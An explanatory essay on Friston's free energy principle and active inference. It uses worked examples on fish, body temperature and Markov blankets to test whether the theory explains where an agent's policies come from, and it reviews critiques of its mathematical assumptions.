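# Active inference and the free energy principle as a theory of adaptive agents, and whether it explains where policies come from

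## What do the free energy principle and active inference claim, and what would it mean to explain a policy?

The free energy principle is a theory about systems that persist, such as cells, brains and animals. In its broadest versions, it covers anything that stays recognisably the same over time. The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced it in the mid-2000s as an account of how the brain perceives. Its central claim is that one can describe a persisting system as if it kept its sensory inputs probable under a model of the world that the theorist attributes to it. Active inference is the account of perception, action and planning that Friston and others have built on the principle. It holds that an animal perceives by adjusting its internal estimates to fit its sensory inputs, and acts by changing the world until those inputs fit its estimates.

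The older way to explain adaptive behaviour is through reward. An animal or a robot learns which actions are rewarded, and so acquires a policy, meaning whatever determines an agent's behaviour. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, tried to connect this approach to the free energy principle. They conceded that "we have no idea about where the policy comes from", and assumed that organisms inherit their policies. Whether the theory can explain more than that depends first on what it claims, and then partly on what one wants from an explanation.

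### Staying in water, staying near 37 °C

A fish spends nearly all its life in water, and a healthy human body stays near 37 °C year-round. Each occupies a small, characteristic part of the range of states open to it, and usually dies if it stays outside that part for long. Friston and Ao define an agent by the states it occupies, so an organism whose temperature crosses certain boundaries becomes something else, "usually a dead agent". They describe the agent statistically by a probability density over states that stays the same over time, which they call the ergodic density. The agent must counter random disturbances that keep pushing it out of its usual states, and Friston and Ao say it does so by acting.

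Surprisal measures how improbable an observation is under a given model. It is the negative logarithm of the observation's probability, −ln p(o). An observation that is certain has a surprisal of 0, the result of a fair coin toss 0.69, and a one-in-a-thousand event 6.9. Friston usually writes "surprise", which has caused much confusion, and Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, switched to "surprisal" to distinguish the quantity from the feeling. Surprisal depends on the model, so dry skin has a high surprisal for a trout but a low one for a cat. The long-run average of surprisal is entropy, so an agent that keeps its average surprisal low stays within a few characteristic states.

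The model is a generative model, a joint probability distribution over observations and the hidden causes that produce them. It usually consists of a prior, which gives the probability of each hidden cause before any observation, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation given a hidden cause. Writers in this field call such distributions "beliefs". The word does not imply awareness, and a bacterium can have beliefs in this sense if its internal states vary with its surroundings in the right way.

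An agent cannot in general work out surprisal directly, because p(o) is a sum over every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives a sense of the scale: a model with only 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values, already requires a sum of 10⁸⁰ terms. Variational free energy is a way round this. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p. The divergence is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. If q(s) is the agent's current estimate of the hidden state s, and p(s | o) is the estimate that exact Bayesian reasoning would give after observation o, then the free energy is

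F = −ln p(o) + D( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ).

Since the divergence D is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprisal. The agent could not compute either D or the surprisal, but F also equals the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s), which needs only the agent's estimate and its generative model. Friston and Ao credit this technique to the physicist Richard Feynman, and machine learning researchers have long used it. F is a statistical quantity, distinct from the free energy of thermodynamics.

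### A fish with two hidden states

Suppose a fish's model has two hidden states, being in the river (prior probability 0.9) and being on the bank (0.1). Its skin registers "wet" nine times in ten in the river and two times in ten on the bank. The probability of "dry" is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and its surprisal is 1.772. "Wet" has probability 0.83 and surprisal 0.186. The fish's skin now registers "dry".

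| What happens | Observation | Estimated probability of river | Surprisal | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate still at the prior | dry | 0.90 | 1.772 | 0.323 | 2.095 |
| Perception revises the estimate | dry | 0.53 | 1.772 | 0 | 1.772 |
| Action changes the observation | wet | 0.53 | 0.186 | 1.075 | 1.261 |
| Perception revises the estimate again | wet | 0.98 | 0.186 | 0 | 0.186 |

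Perception lowers free energy from 2.095 to 1.772 and can take it no lower. The bound is now tight, but the surprisal has not moved: the fish has an accurate estimate of a bad situation. Only a flop back into the river changes the observation. Free energy then falls to 1.261, even though the divergence jumps, because the old estimate suddenly fits badly, and a further round of perception clears that up. (The example starts from the same prior for both observations. A model with memory would carry its revised estimate forward.)

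The same free energy also splits into complexity, which is the divergence of the estimate from the prior, and inaccuracy, which is how poorly the estimate predicts the observation. Friston and Ao point out that action can change only the inaccuracy. When the fish gets back into the river, for example, complexity stays at 0.448 and inaccuracy drops from 1.324 to 0.813.

If we swap the two prior probabilities, so that the model gives 0.9 to the bank, "dry" has a surprisal of 0.315 and "wet" one of 1.309. Under the same rule, the animal now leaves the river and stays out. The arithmetic itself doesn't favour water. The fish goes back because its model gives being in water the higher prior probability, and one can reasonably ask how it came to have that model and not the other.

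Buckley and colleagues make the same point about temperature. An organism's model can contain a desired local temperature as an expectation that perception alone cannot satisfy, so the organism has to act. They note that this assumes such expectations are good for survival, "perhaps arrived at by an evolutionary process". The answer to a familiar objection also depends on the model's expectations. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, report that colleagues who first hear of the theory invariably reply that they ought then to find a dark room and stay in it. The paper's answer is that nobody can do this for long, because dehydration and low blood sugar soon follow, and those are surprising states. This is a fair answer for a creature whose model makes dehydration improbable, but it takes that model as given.

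### Reward, cost, value and the Bellman equation

Friston and his co-authors present these ideas as an alternative to reinforcement learning and optimal control theory. Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from experience to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number attached to states or actions, and cost is reward with the sign reversed. In Friston and Ao's usage, a cost function just labels states as attractive or costly for a given agent. For example, being sated is attractive and being thirsty is costly. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward. This matters because the best next move often brings no immediate reward.

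Suppose a rat stands three steps from food with a reward of 10, and each step has a reward of −1. The most total reward it can still collect is 9 from one step away, 8 from two steps and 7 from three. These totals are the values of the states. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the value of the state that action leads to, so the value three steps away is −1 + 8 = 7. This relation is the Bellman equation. Once the rat has the values, its policy is simply to step towards the state with the higher value.

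The value of a state depends on how the agent will behave from there on, but the agent needs to know the values to decide how to behave. Engineers often avoid this circularity by starting at the goal and working backwards, as in the example, but an animal that does not yet know where the food is cannot do this. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead let the agent guess the values, act, and correct each guess using the difference between the reward it predicted and the reward it got. Friston and Ao criticize this approach as a theory of living things, but they acknowledge that it has had a notable success in neuroscience, because short bursts of dopamine release in the brain look very much like a signal of that difference.

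Against this, Friston and colleagues proposed in 2009 to specify good behaviour by a probability distribution over desired states, without using reward, value or utility. The fish above works this way, staying wet because its model predicts wetness and not because anyone rewards it. This changes the mathematics, and perhaps what one should look for in the brain, but it is less clear that it changes the account of where policies come from. Someone, or some process, must supply the reward in a reinforcement learning model, and the same is true of the desired distribution in an active inference model.

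The vocabularies also overlap, which can mislead. Friston and Ao use "value" to mean the logarithm of the ergodic density, so a valuable state is one that the agent visits often. Whether that is the same thing as the rat's 7, 8 and 9 is a substantial question that the shared word does not settle.

### Three things called a policy

"Policy" has the same trouble, and worse, because three senses are in use within this one literature.

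For Friston and Ao, a policy is an expected flow, the average direction and speed at which the state of the agent and its surroundings changes, leaving out random effects. They distinguish it from action, which responds to momentary disturbances. Action is like a helmsman's correction for each gust, and the policy is like the course he is trying to hold. The flow depends on both the agent and its environment, so it changes when a fish moves into a faster river, even if the fish's reflexes stay the same.

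In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps states to actions. Friston and colleagues used the word in a similar sense in 2009, for the dependence of action on sensory signals. Such a map belongs to the agent alone and stays the same in the faster river.

Current active inference mostly treats time as discrete steps, and in that setting a policy is a sequence of actions. *Synthetic Spatial Foraging With Active Inference in a Geocaching Task* defines policies as "sequences of actions or plans", and de Vries defines a policy as a sequence of future control states. The agent considers several sequences and favours those with low expected free energy, a score for how well a sequence should turn out. A sequence is much shorter-lived than a flow or a map, because the agent may drop it after one step and plan again.

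Someone walking home from the station has a policy in all three senses. The flow is the route her position tends to trace, the map is her rule for which way to turn at each corner, and the sequence is "left, left, straight on". A theory could predict the sequence very well without explaining why her rule takes her home at all.

### From the cortex to everything that persists

The scope of the theory has grown greatly. *A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005) dealt with the brain's responses to stimuli, and started from the premise that the sensory brain has evolved to infer the causes of changes in its inputs. In the 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues made action central and started from any adaptive agent that has to keep to a limited repertoire of states. Their argument still relied on evolution, because it needed the agent's sense organs to be well matched to the states they track,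 and they assumed that natural selection had ensured this. Friston and Ao then described agents as random dynamical systems, which move under both regular forces and noise.

Later versions of the principle mostly leave agents out of their premises. Friston, Sengupta and Auletta (2014) claimed that inference emerges in any weakly mixing ergodic random dynamical system, which means, roughly, any noisy system that settles into stable long-run statistics and loses the trace of where it started. De Vries (2026) describes the principle as a general least-action principle for natural systems that maintain their structure and function. In physics, a least-action principle identifies the path a system takes as the one that makes some quantity as small as possible (strictly, stationary). *Forced Friends*, a paper that disputes the comparison with physics, notes that the exact mathematical form of the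 principle has changed over the years, although it has always used the variational calculus. An argument that holds for one version may therefore not hold for another, so it is worth checking a paper's date.

This widening has also separated the free energy principle from active inference. The principle is a claim about how persisting systems can be described, given certain assumptions. In much current work, active inference is a kind of model that researchers write for a particular creature and task. De Vries explains that the physical derivation gives equations for how a system's states change, and that reading the internal states as encoding beliefs about the outside world is a further step, "not forced by the dynamics themselves". Everything inferential in the theory rests on that step. Buckley and colleagues draw a related distinction within brain science, between the central theory,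 which explains cognition as Bayesian inference, and process theories about which variables in the brain implement that inference.

*A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data* (Smith, Friston and Whyte, 2022) treats active inference as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formal model of choice for an agent that cannot see the full state of its world. Researchers can adapt this model to almost any cognitive task and fit it to data. If it fits someone's choices well, that is evidence for that particular model, with the preferences that the modeller or the fitting procedure put into it, but little evidence about persisting systems in general. A proof about persisting systems would not show that the model fits.

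### Four questions about a policy

"Where does the policy come from?" can mean at least four things. Take a woman who steps out into a cold evening, begins to shiver, and goes back for her coat.

1. Which policy does she have? An answer describes the regularity: below a certain temperature this body shivers and this person fetches a coat.
2. How does she compute the policy from goals she already has? Given that she is to stay near 37 °C, and given what she knows about coats and cupboards, some procedure has to turn these into a trip back to the hall.
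3. How did she acquire it within her lifetime? No infant fetches a coat. At some point she learned what coats do.
4. How did it first arise, and how did she come to inherit it? Nobody taught her to shiver, or set the temperature at which shivering starts.

An answer to one of these questions need not answer another. A thermostat's wiring diagram fully explains its computation but not why the dial is set to 20. Similarly, the Bellman equation turns a reward function into a policy but does not explain the reward function itself. A bird that inherits its song and a bird that learns the same song from a neighbour have the same policy but quite different histories. A complete record of an animal's movements would answer the descriptive question but not the other three.

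Learning and origin are the easiest to confuse, because authors describe both as optimisation over time. The difference matters for Friston and Ao's assumption about inheritance. They infer that policies are heritable because species evolve by natural selection and do not appear from nothing, and they suppose that offspring may inherit a value or cost function that encodes the policy. This addresses the second half of the fourth question, how a policy passes from parent to offspring. It does not explain how the first policy or cost function arose, which had to happen before anything could inherit it.

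## How can an agent be described as a random dynamical system with an ergodic density?

Friston and Ao bring in inheritance only halfway through their paper. Before that, they try to get as far as they can from the fact that an agent exists and goes on existing. They treat the agent as a random dynamical system and derive from this a density over its states, and then a claim about what its actions must achieve. Some of the steps are ordinary mathematics and others are assumptions. A small example helps to tell them apart. It reduces the temperature of a human body to a single number x that tends back towards 37 °C while random disturbances push it about.

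### Dividing up the states

To specify which states belong to an agent, Friston and Ao sort states into four groups. External states include forces, temperatures and physiological conditions. Sensory states include the activity of light receptors in the eye, and action is the activity of the nerves that drive the muscles. Internal states include the activity of neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. External states influence internal ones only through the senses, and internal states influence external ones only through action. Sensory states and action therefore form a Markov blanket, so given the blanket states, the external states carry no further information about the internal ones.

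In the example, the warmth of the blood is an external state, even though the blood is inside the skin. The firing of temperature receptors is a sensory state, the nerve signals to shivering muscles and sweat glands are action, and activity in the brain region that regulates temperature is an internal state. Friston and Ao call external states "hidden" because internal states have no direct access to them. In a single cell, the blanket may coincide with the cell surface, but Friston and Ao concede that the body's surface is a poor guide to the blanket in larger animals.

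The states are also macroscopic, meaning that they are slow, large-scale averages over many fast microscopic variables. Friston and Ao illustrate this with a simulation of sixteen coupled Lorenz oscillators. Each oscillator follows three equations whose solutions never settle down or repeat. When the noise is weak, the oscillators move together and their average traces the same shape as a single oscillator would. When Friston and Ao raised the standard deviation of the noise from 2 to 32, the oscillators stopped moving together and the collective pattern vanished. Because this kind of order is easy to destroy as well as to produce, they think its survival in living things needs an explanation.

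### The equation of motion

The general equation is dx/dt = f(x, a) + ω, where f is the flow, a is action and ω is random fluctuation. It is awkward to analyse as it stands, because action depends on sensory and internal states, and through them on the past. Friston and Ao get round this by splitting action into two parts. The average action in a given state goes into the flow, and whatever is left over joins the noise. The flow then depends only on the current state, and this flow is what they call a policy. (Their x also includes velocity, acceleration and so on, which the example leaves out.)

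For the body, the equation is

dx = −k(x − 37) dt + noise.

Let k be 2 per hour, so that a body at 36.5 °C initially warms at an average rate of 1 °C per hour, then more slowly as it approaches 37 °C. The noise represents draughts, meals and exertion. Its strength is the diffusion coefficient Γ = 0.08 °C² per hour, so noise alone would add 2Γ = 0.16 °C² to the variance every hour. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

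The term −k(x − 37) combines the physics of heat loss with the average effect of shivering and sweating, and neither the equation nor the value of k shows how much each contributes.

### From the equation to a density

Imagine a million copies of the same person, all at exactly 37 °C at noon. The noise differs from copy to copy, so their temperatures drift apart. The Fokker-Planck equation describes how the density p of the copies changes:

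∂p/∂t = Γ ∂²p/∂x² − ∂(f p)/∂x.

The first term is the spreading of copies by noise, and the second is their movement along the flow. Copies neither appear nor disappear, so p always adds up to 1.

The density stops changing when the two terms cancel. With one variable, this happens when Γ dp/dx = f p. Dividing by Γp gives d(ln p)/dx = −k(x − 37)/Γ, so p is proportional to exp(−k(x − 37)²/2Γ). This is a bell curve centred on 37 °C, with a variance of Γ/k = 0.08/2 = 0.04 °C² and a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. If k is 0, no such solution exists, and the variance grows by 0.16 °C² per hour without limit.

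| Time since noon | Standard deviation with k = 2 | Standard deviation with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.16 °C | 0.20 °C |
| 1 hour | 0.20 °C | 0.40 °C |
| 4 hours | 0.20 °C | 0.80 °C |
| 25 hours | 0.20 °C | 2.00 °C |
| 100 hours | 0.20 °C | 4.00 °C |

Friston and Ao define their density as the general version of this solution, for any number of variables. It depends only on the flow and the strength of the noise, so in principle one can work out from those two where the system will spend its time. But different combinations of flow and noise can give the same density. Doubling k to 4 gives a variance of 0.02 °C², and so does halving Γ to 0.04. Friston and Ao say that action both steers the flow and damps the fluctuations, but one could not tell from the density alone how much of each a particular body does.

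### Stationary and ergodic

So far, the density describes many copies at one moment. Friston and Ao also interpret it as the share of time that one individual spends in each state. On this reading, a single body's temperature is between 36.6 and 37.4 °C about 95% of the time, and above 37.4 °C for an average of 33 minutes a day.

The second reading also requires the density to be ergodic. A density is stationary if it does not change with time. It is ergodic if, in addition, one individual followed for long enough visits the states in the proportions that the density gives. Friston and Ao treat the two properties as the same when they write that the density must be ergodic, "that is, an invariant probability measure", because invariance only means that the density is stationary. If half the people in a population have a lifelong set point of 36.6 °C and the other half one of 37.4 °C, with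 the same small fluctuations around each, the density for the whole population has two humps and never changes, so it is stationary. It is not ergodic, because each person stays near one set point instead of spending half their time in each hump.

The temperature equation has both properties, because the effect of the body's starting temperature soon fades. A difference of 1 °C at noon shrinks on average to about 0.02 °C by two o'clock. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) makes this kind of fading part of what it means to be a thing, which he defines as a weakly mixing system that has an attracting set. Ergodicity is therefore closer to a condition for being a thing, whereas the earlier paper by Friston and Ao attributed it to agents on the grounds that they exist.

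The theory needs ergodicity here because, as *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out, this assumption lets us treat averages of surprisal as entropies. It is doubtful that organisms are ergodic, although McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, allow that core body temperature may be close to ergodic.

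### Entropy, dispersion and attractors

Under the stationary density, the surprisal is −0.69 at 37.0 °C, −0.19 at 37.2 °C and 11.8 at 38 °C. (Some values are negative because temperature is continuous, and a density per degree can exceed 1. Only the differences matter.) The long-run average surprisal is −0.19, which is the entropy of the density. A temperature spread evenly over 0.83 °C would have the same entropy. Without the pull towards 37 °C, the entropy after 25 hours is 2.11, equivalent to an even spread over 8.3 °C.

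Noise raises the density's entropy at a rate of Γ divided by the variance, or 0.08/0.04 = 2 per hour, and the flow lowers it at a rate of k, also 2 per hour. The two balance, so the density keeps its shape. Friston and Ao give a general formula for the noise's contribution, which increases with the strength of the fluctuations and the steepness of the density's slopes. They link it to the fluctuation theorem, a generalisation of the second law of thermodynamics, and conclude that without an opposing flow the system would eventually leave any bounded set of states.

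They then restate the result in terms of random attractors. The strict definition concerns where different starting points lead under the same history of noise. If two bodies start at 36 °C and 38 °C and undergo exactly the same draughts and meals, the noise cancels out of the difference between them, which shrinks from 2 °C to 0.27 °C in an hour and to 0.04 °C in two. All starting temperatures converge on one moving value, which is the random attractor. If k is 0, the difference stays at 2 °C and there is no attractor.

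Friston and Ao suggest thinking of entropy as the volume of the attractor, under the simplifying assumption that the agent visits every state in it equally often. This doesn't quite fit the example, where the attractor is a single point whatever the entropy. There, entropy is better thought of as the volume of the range over which the point wanders. They add that an attractor can have a small volume and still have a complicated shape, which matters for animals that move and act as well as maintaining a temperature of 37 °C.

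### Does persistence imply that action minimises entropy?

Friston and Ao claim that action produces these attractors by minimising entropy. They write this as a* = arg min H(X | m), where H is the entropy of the hidden states X, m is the agent, and a* is the action for which H is lowest. They call this "the basic premise, upon which the rest of this paper builds", which is a fair label. Others sometimes present it as something stronger. In Buckley and colleagues' summary of the argument, organisms must minimise the dispersion of their states "by the very fact of their existence".

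If we define an agent by the limited range of states it occupies, then an agent that persists has a concentrated density more or less by definition. If noise also spreads that density, the Fokker-Planck equation requires some flow to offset the spreading. But neither conclusion implies anything about action.

The position x of a bead on a weak spring in a jar of syrup obeys the same equation as the temperature, with the bead's resting position in place of 37. Molecules knock the bead about, the spring pulls it back, and the drag is so strong that its inertia hardly matters. It therefore has the same kind of bell curve, with an entropy that stays constant because the spring offsets the noise, and the same kind of random attractor. The bead keeps to a few characteristic states for as long as the spring holds, without sensing or doing anything. Friston and Ao's formalism allows for such objects,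 since they show later in the paper that a mass moving in a potential, with friction, fits the same general equations.

The bead is arguably not an agent, because it has no internal states that act on the world through a blanket. Friston makes a similar distinction in 2019 between inert particles and active ones whose internal states matter for their behaviour. If this is right, as it seems to be, the division into four kinds of state separates the body from the bead, since both have a concentrated density. To find out whether a body's temperature depends on its actions, one would have to interfere with them, for example by blocking shivering and seeing whether the temperature varies more. It probably would in a cold room, but might not in a bath kept at 37 °C.

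Even where action does contribute, survival shows only that the entropy is low enough, not that it is as low as possible. A body with k = 4 would have a lower entropy than the one in the example, and a body with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C would have a higher one, but both could live a long time. In a related objection, McGregor and colleagues argue that an organism can export thermodynamic entropy, as living things do, without minimising the entropy of either its senses or its internal states, and that more complex systems may well be better at regulating themselves than simple ones.

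They also cite a concession by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, whose 1970 paper argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Conant and Ashby measured regulation by entropy, but admitted that mathematicians can construct cases in which entropy is essentially independent of the size of the error. For example, suppose a body spends half its time within about 0.05 °C of 34 °C and the other half equally close to 40 °C. Its entropy is −0.88, well below the healthy body's −0.19, even though its typical error is 3 °C.

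The difficulty is that entropy does not depend on where the density is centred. In the temperature example, the entropy is ½ ln(2πeΓ/k), which does not include the mean of 37 °C. A body that regulated its temperature just as tightly around 20 °C would have the same entropy. Friston and Ao partly address this by making the entropy conditional on the agent. They warn that a system may have low entropy in the ordinary sense but very high conditional entropy if its states are not the characteristic ones. For example, a corpse at a steady 20 °C has low entropy in the ordinary sense, but its surprisal under the living body's density is about 3,600.

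This answer uses the living body's density as a fixed standard, but in the formula a* = arg min H(X | m), the density changes with action. So action might be reducing either of two different quantities: the spread of the states that actually occur, or their surprisal under a density given in advance.

In a 2009 simulation, Friston and colleagues gave an agent a generative model in which it expected to move like a Lorenz oscillator, in an environment with no such motion. Without action or outside forces, the agent's states decayed to a single point, zero. With action, the agent followed the Lorenz pattern and kept to it even when an outside force pushed it off course. Its actions therefore kept its observations close to the model's predictions while spreading its states over a larger range than they would otherwise have occupied. Keeping observations close to predictions can explain why this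 agent moves, but reducing the spread of its states cannot. The explanation still depends on a model that the experimenters supplied.

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) describes its subject as systems that "look as if" they are estimating the causes of their sensory states. One could take the whole argument in this more modest way and say that a body at 37 °C looks as if it is keeping its surprisal low, without claiming that it acts in order to do so. This is much easier to defend, but it would also be true of the bead, at least as far as the density is concerned.

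### From hidden states to sensory states

Even if we grant the premise, the agent has no direct access to its hidden states. Friston and Ao argue that action can minimise the entropy of the sensory states instead, and that this is equivalent to minimising the entropy of the hidden states under two conditions. The mapping from hidden to sensory states must be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so that each sensory reading corresponds to one hidden state. The mapping's sensitivity must also be constant over the range of states the agent encounters.

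If a noiseless temperature receptor fires five more times per second for each extra degree, the entropy of its firing rate is the entropy of the temperature plus ln 5, or −0.19 + 1.61 = 1.42. The added constant doesn't depend on what the body does, so whatever lowers one entropy lowers the other by the same amount.

The first condition fails if the receptor responds only to the distance from 37 °C. It then gives the same reading at 36 °C and 38 °C, so a body that jumped back and forth between the two would have perfectly steady sensations. The second condition fails if the receptor saturates in the heat, so that above 40 °C it responds with only 0.05 extra firings per degree. A body whose temperature varied around 42 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, twice that of the healthy body, would then have a sensory entropy of −2.49, far below 1.42. An agent that cared only about steady sensations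 would therefore do better by overheating.

In 2009, Friston and colleagues were more cautious about this step. They wrote that it was "necessary but not sufficient" to minimise sensory entropy, so they appealed to natural selection to provide well-matched sense organs. In the 2011 paper, the assumption of constant sensitivity replaces this appeal. That assumption is strong, because many real receptors respond well only within a limited range.

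### From the long run to each moment

Sensory entropy is a long-run average, but an agent has to act now. Friston and Ao argue that action need only reduce the surprisal of the present sensory state at every moment, since the long-run entropy is the average of those surprisals. They add that this may find only a local minimum.

The action with the lowest surprisal now may not have the lowest average surprisal over time. Suppose someone is in a cabin on a cold evening with a dying fire. If she stays inside, her temperature is 37.0 °C for the first hour and 36.4 °C for the next eight. If she goes out for firewood, it is 36.6 °C for the first hour and 37.0 °C for the next eight. Staying gives lower surprisal during the first hour, −0.69 against 1.31, but over all nine hours the average is 3.3 for staying and −0.5 for going out.

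Minimising surprisal at each moment separately gives the right answer only if what she does now has no effect on later surprisals, or if those effects happen to favour the same action. Friston and Ao's use of velocities and accelerations lets the agent anticipate the very near future, but not the state of the fire at midnight. This is one reason it matters that current active inference compares whole sequences of actions.

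### The policy has to be there already

The agent cannot compute even the present surprisal, so it lowers free energy instead, as in the example of the fish. In Friston and Ao's account, the generative model contains equations for how the hidden states will move, and these equations produce predictions about what the agent will sense. Perception and action both reduce the prediction error, which is the difference between prediction and sensation. Action is not part of the model, but it makes the model's predictions come true.

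Suppose the model of the person in the cabin predicts that her temperature will return to 37 °C at the rate k = 2 per hour. At 36.7 °C, she should be warming by 0.6 °C per hour. If a draught slows this to 0.1 °C per hour, the error is 0.5 °C per hour, and shivering can supply the missing heat. Friston and Ao assume that action removes such differences on average. The actual flow then matches the predicted flow, which is how they come to identify the policy with a prior in the generative model.

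But the correction makes sense only relative to the prediction, just as the fish returned to the river only because its model favoured water. Friston and Ao acknowledge this dependence when they write that, for action to suppress fluctuations around the expected flow, "the agent must have a policy".

Friston and Ao partly explain how the prior and the world come to agree, through what they call circular causality. The agent learns the parameters of its model from its environment, and the model's predictions guide the actions that determine which parts of the environment it meets. This could explain why a settled agent's expectations match its experience, but the expectations of a body that had spent its life at 35 °C, and had learned to expect 35 °C, would match its experience just as well.

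## Do living things meet the mathematical assumptions?

The bodies in the temperature example never grow, learn, reproduce or die. The same equation always describes them, so their probability density is likely to settle. Real organisms do all of these things, and critics doubt that they have an unchanging density. Critics also doubt that a Markov blanket separates organisms from their surroundings in the way the theory needs.

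### A density for something that grows and dies

Some kinds of change are compatible with assuming a stable density. Human temperature follows a daily rhythm, so its density at four in the morning differs from its density at six in the evening, but the average over a whole day can stay the same for months. The effect of a draught fades within a few hours, while the set point moves over years, if it moves at all. Between those two time scales, it makes sense to speak of the density of someone's temperature. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a growing girl's height, because she passes 120 cm once and doesn't come back to it. What she learns, such as what a coat is for, usually stays with her too.

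Learning is awkward for a theory of policies because it changes the flow, which is what Friston and Ao mean by a policy. Counting the learned quantities, such as the strengths of connections between neurons, as further states gives a larger space in which the flow stays fixed. But a person passes through this larger space only once, from infancy to old age, and an ergodic density requires her to keep returning to earlier states.

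Death raises a more basic problem, because the density described by the Fokker-Planck equation includes dead copies. If 1% of a million copies die each year, about 366,000 are alive after a century and 43 after a thousand years, so the only density that never changes is the one in which every copy is dead. Friston and Ao's definition suggests leaving out the dead, since they are no longer the same agent. The density among the survivors can stop changing, but it depends on which copies die as well as on the flow and the noise.

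Suppose that bodies with no temperature regulation (k = 0 and the same noise as before) die on reaching 34 °C or 40 °C. Eventually, half of those still alive die every 32 hours, but the temperatures of the survivors follow a fixed distribution with a standard deviation of 1.3 °C. An observer who saw only the survivors might well conclude that they have a policy for staying warm. The observer would have to look at the death rate to find out that they have none.

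A population also can't always stand in for an individual, as the example of people with different set points showed. Suppose a river holds 990 young salmon and 10 adults year after year. Adults make up 1% of the population density, but most of the fish die young, and a survivor may spend a third of its life as an adult. If we treat each new egg as the continuation of a fish that has died, the whole chain might visit every stage in the same proportions as the population, but the steady state would then belong to a lineage rather than a fish.

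Enactive cognitive scientists, who see an organism as continually producing and maintaining itself, object on related grounds. For them, what persists is the way an organism's processes sustain one another, and the states it passes through depend on its history. A tadpole and the frog it becomes share few states, although they are the same animal. If we define an agent by the states it occupies, we have to say either that the tadpole was a different agent or that the agent's characteristic states include many it never returns to.

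Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, replies that the principle requires only what he calls local ergodicity, not ergodicity in the usual sense. Local ergodicity is the kind of recurrence found in any system with an attractor. The organism keeps returning to some characteristic states but need not visit every state open to it. He adds that most biological processes arguably maintain set points. He says that where set points drift, a model needs extra structure to describe how the organism sets and maintains them.

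This is a good answer for temperature, since a body returns to about 37 °C many times a day. It helps less with the coat, because the extra structure would have to describe how someone acquires the habit, which is most of what we wanted to know about her policy.

Later versions of the principle replace the unchanging density with probabilities over paths, which are whole histories of a system's states. The path from egg to tadpole to frog can be highly probable even if no state along it ever recurs. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, build on this version, which can also describe things that appear, travel and vanish, such as lightning bolts. Paths handle growth and death much better than densities do. But the difficulty about individuals and populations remains, because each frog supplies only one path. To estimate that path's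 probability, we need either many frogs we can treat as alike or a model of how frogs develop.

### Two definitions of a Markov blanket

The derivation also has problems that would remain even if organisms lived forever. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a mathematician who had worked with Friston, describes the principle as having been "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations, despite Friston's considerable progress towards them. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai examined Friston's 2013 argument step by step in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021).

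Biehl and colleagues found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. The first requires that external states do not act directly on internal or active states, and that internal states do not act directly on external or sensory states. The second requires that internal and external states are independent in the steady-state density, given the blanket states. Friston had switched between the two, but Biehl and colleagues proved that neither implies the other. One of their examples, a system of four variables, meets the first definition but not the second, because its internal and external states still have a correlation of 0.15 when the blanket states are held fixed.

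Two things with no direct contact can remain correlated even when we know everything passing between them now, because both may depend on what passed between them earlier. Suppose the woman in the cabin put a log on the fire an hour ago and then went into the next room. Her present sensations and muscle signals contain no information about the log, but she remembers it, so anyone who could read her memory would make a better guess about the fire. Her memory and the fire both depend on what her blanket states were an hour ago.

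Any useful memory has this effect. Biehl and colleagues point out that if the second definition holds, the internal states predict the external ones no better than the blanket states do. A creature with a strict blanket at every instant could remember the log, but the memory would add nothing about the fire to what the creature could already feel.

The derivation also relies on assumptions that Friston did not originally state. With two or more variables, part of a flow, called the solenoidal part, can circulate along contours of equal probability without changing the density. The temperature example has no such part because it has only one variable. The 2013 argument treats the strength of this circulation as the same in every state and leaves out its effects between different groups of states. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one moment to the next. These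 assumptions are not unusual in a physical model, but a result that depends on them does not apply to everything that persists.

### A counterexample to the free energy lemma

The step that turns physics into inference is a result that Friston called the free energy lemma. It asserts that the internal states of any such system encode a belief about the external states, and that internal and active states move so as to reduce the free energy of that belief. Biehl and colleagues gave several counterexamples, of which the simplest has four numbers, each measured as a deviation from its average. The active state a tends back towards zero. The external state ψ does so too, but a also pushes it:

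da/dt = −a + noise,  dψ/dt = −ψ + a/2 + noise.

The sensory and internal states fluctuate around zero and are not connected to anything. This system has a steady state and satisfies both definitions of a blanket. In the long run, the best estimate of ψ given a is a/4.

The belief in the lemma depends only on the internal state, which carries no information about a. Suppose the internal state encodes a belief centred on ψ = 0. When a is 2, the best estimate of ψ is 0.5, and the belief's slight error adds to the slope of the free energy. The lemma then implies that a should change at a rate of −2.12, but the actual rate is −2. A belief centred on 0.5 would correct this, but when a is 0 it implies a rate of 0.12 instead of 0. No single belief gives the right rate for every value of a.

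This system meets the conditions of the lemma, but it doesn't seem to be an agent, since its internal state doesn't respond to the world. If the lemma is supposed to show that agents infer, its conditions need to distinguish agents from other systems.

A second example shows that the lemma can hold for a belief that is badly wrong. The best estimate of the external state is half the sensory state, so it is 0 when the sensory state is 0. But the equations of motion are the same whether we attribute to the system a fixed belief centred on 0, on 10, or on a number arbitrarily far from the best estimate, so the system's motion does not determine what it believes.

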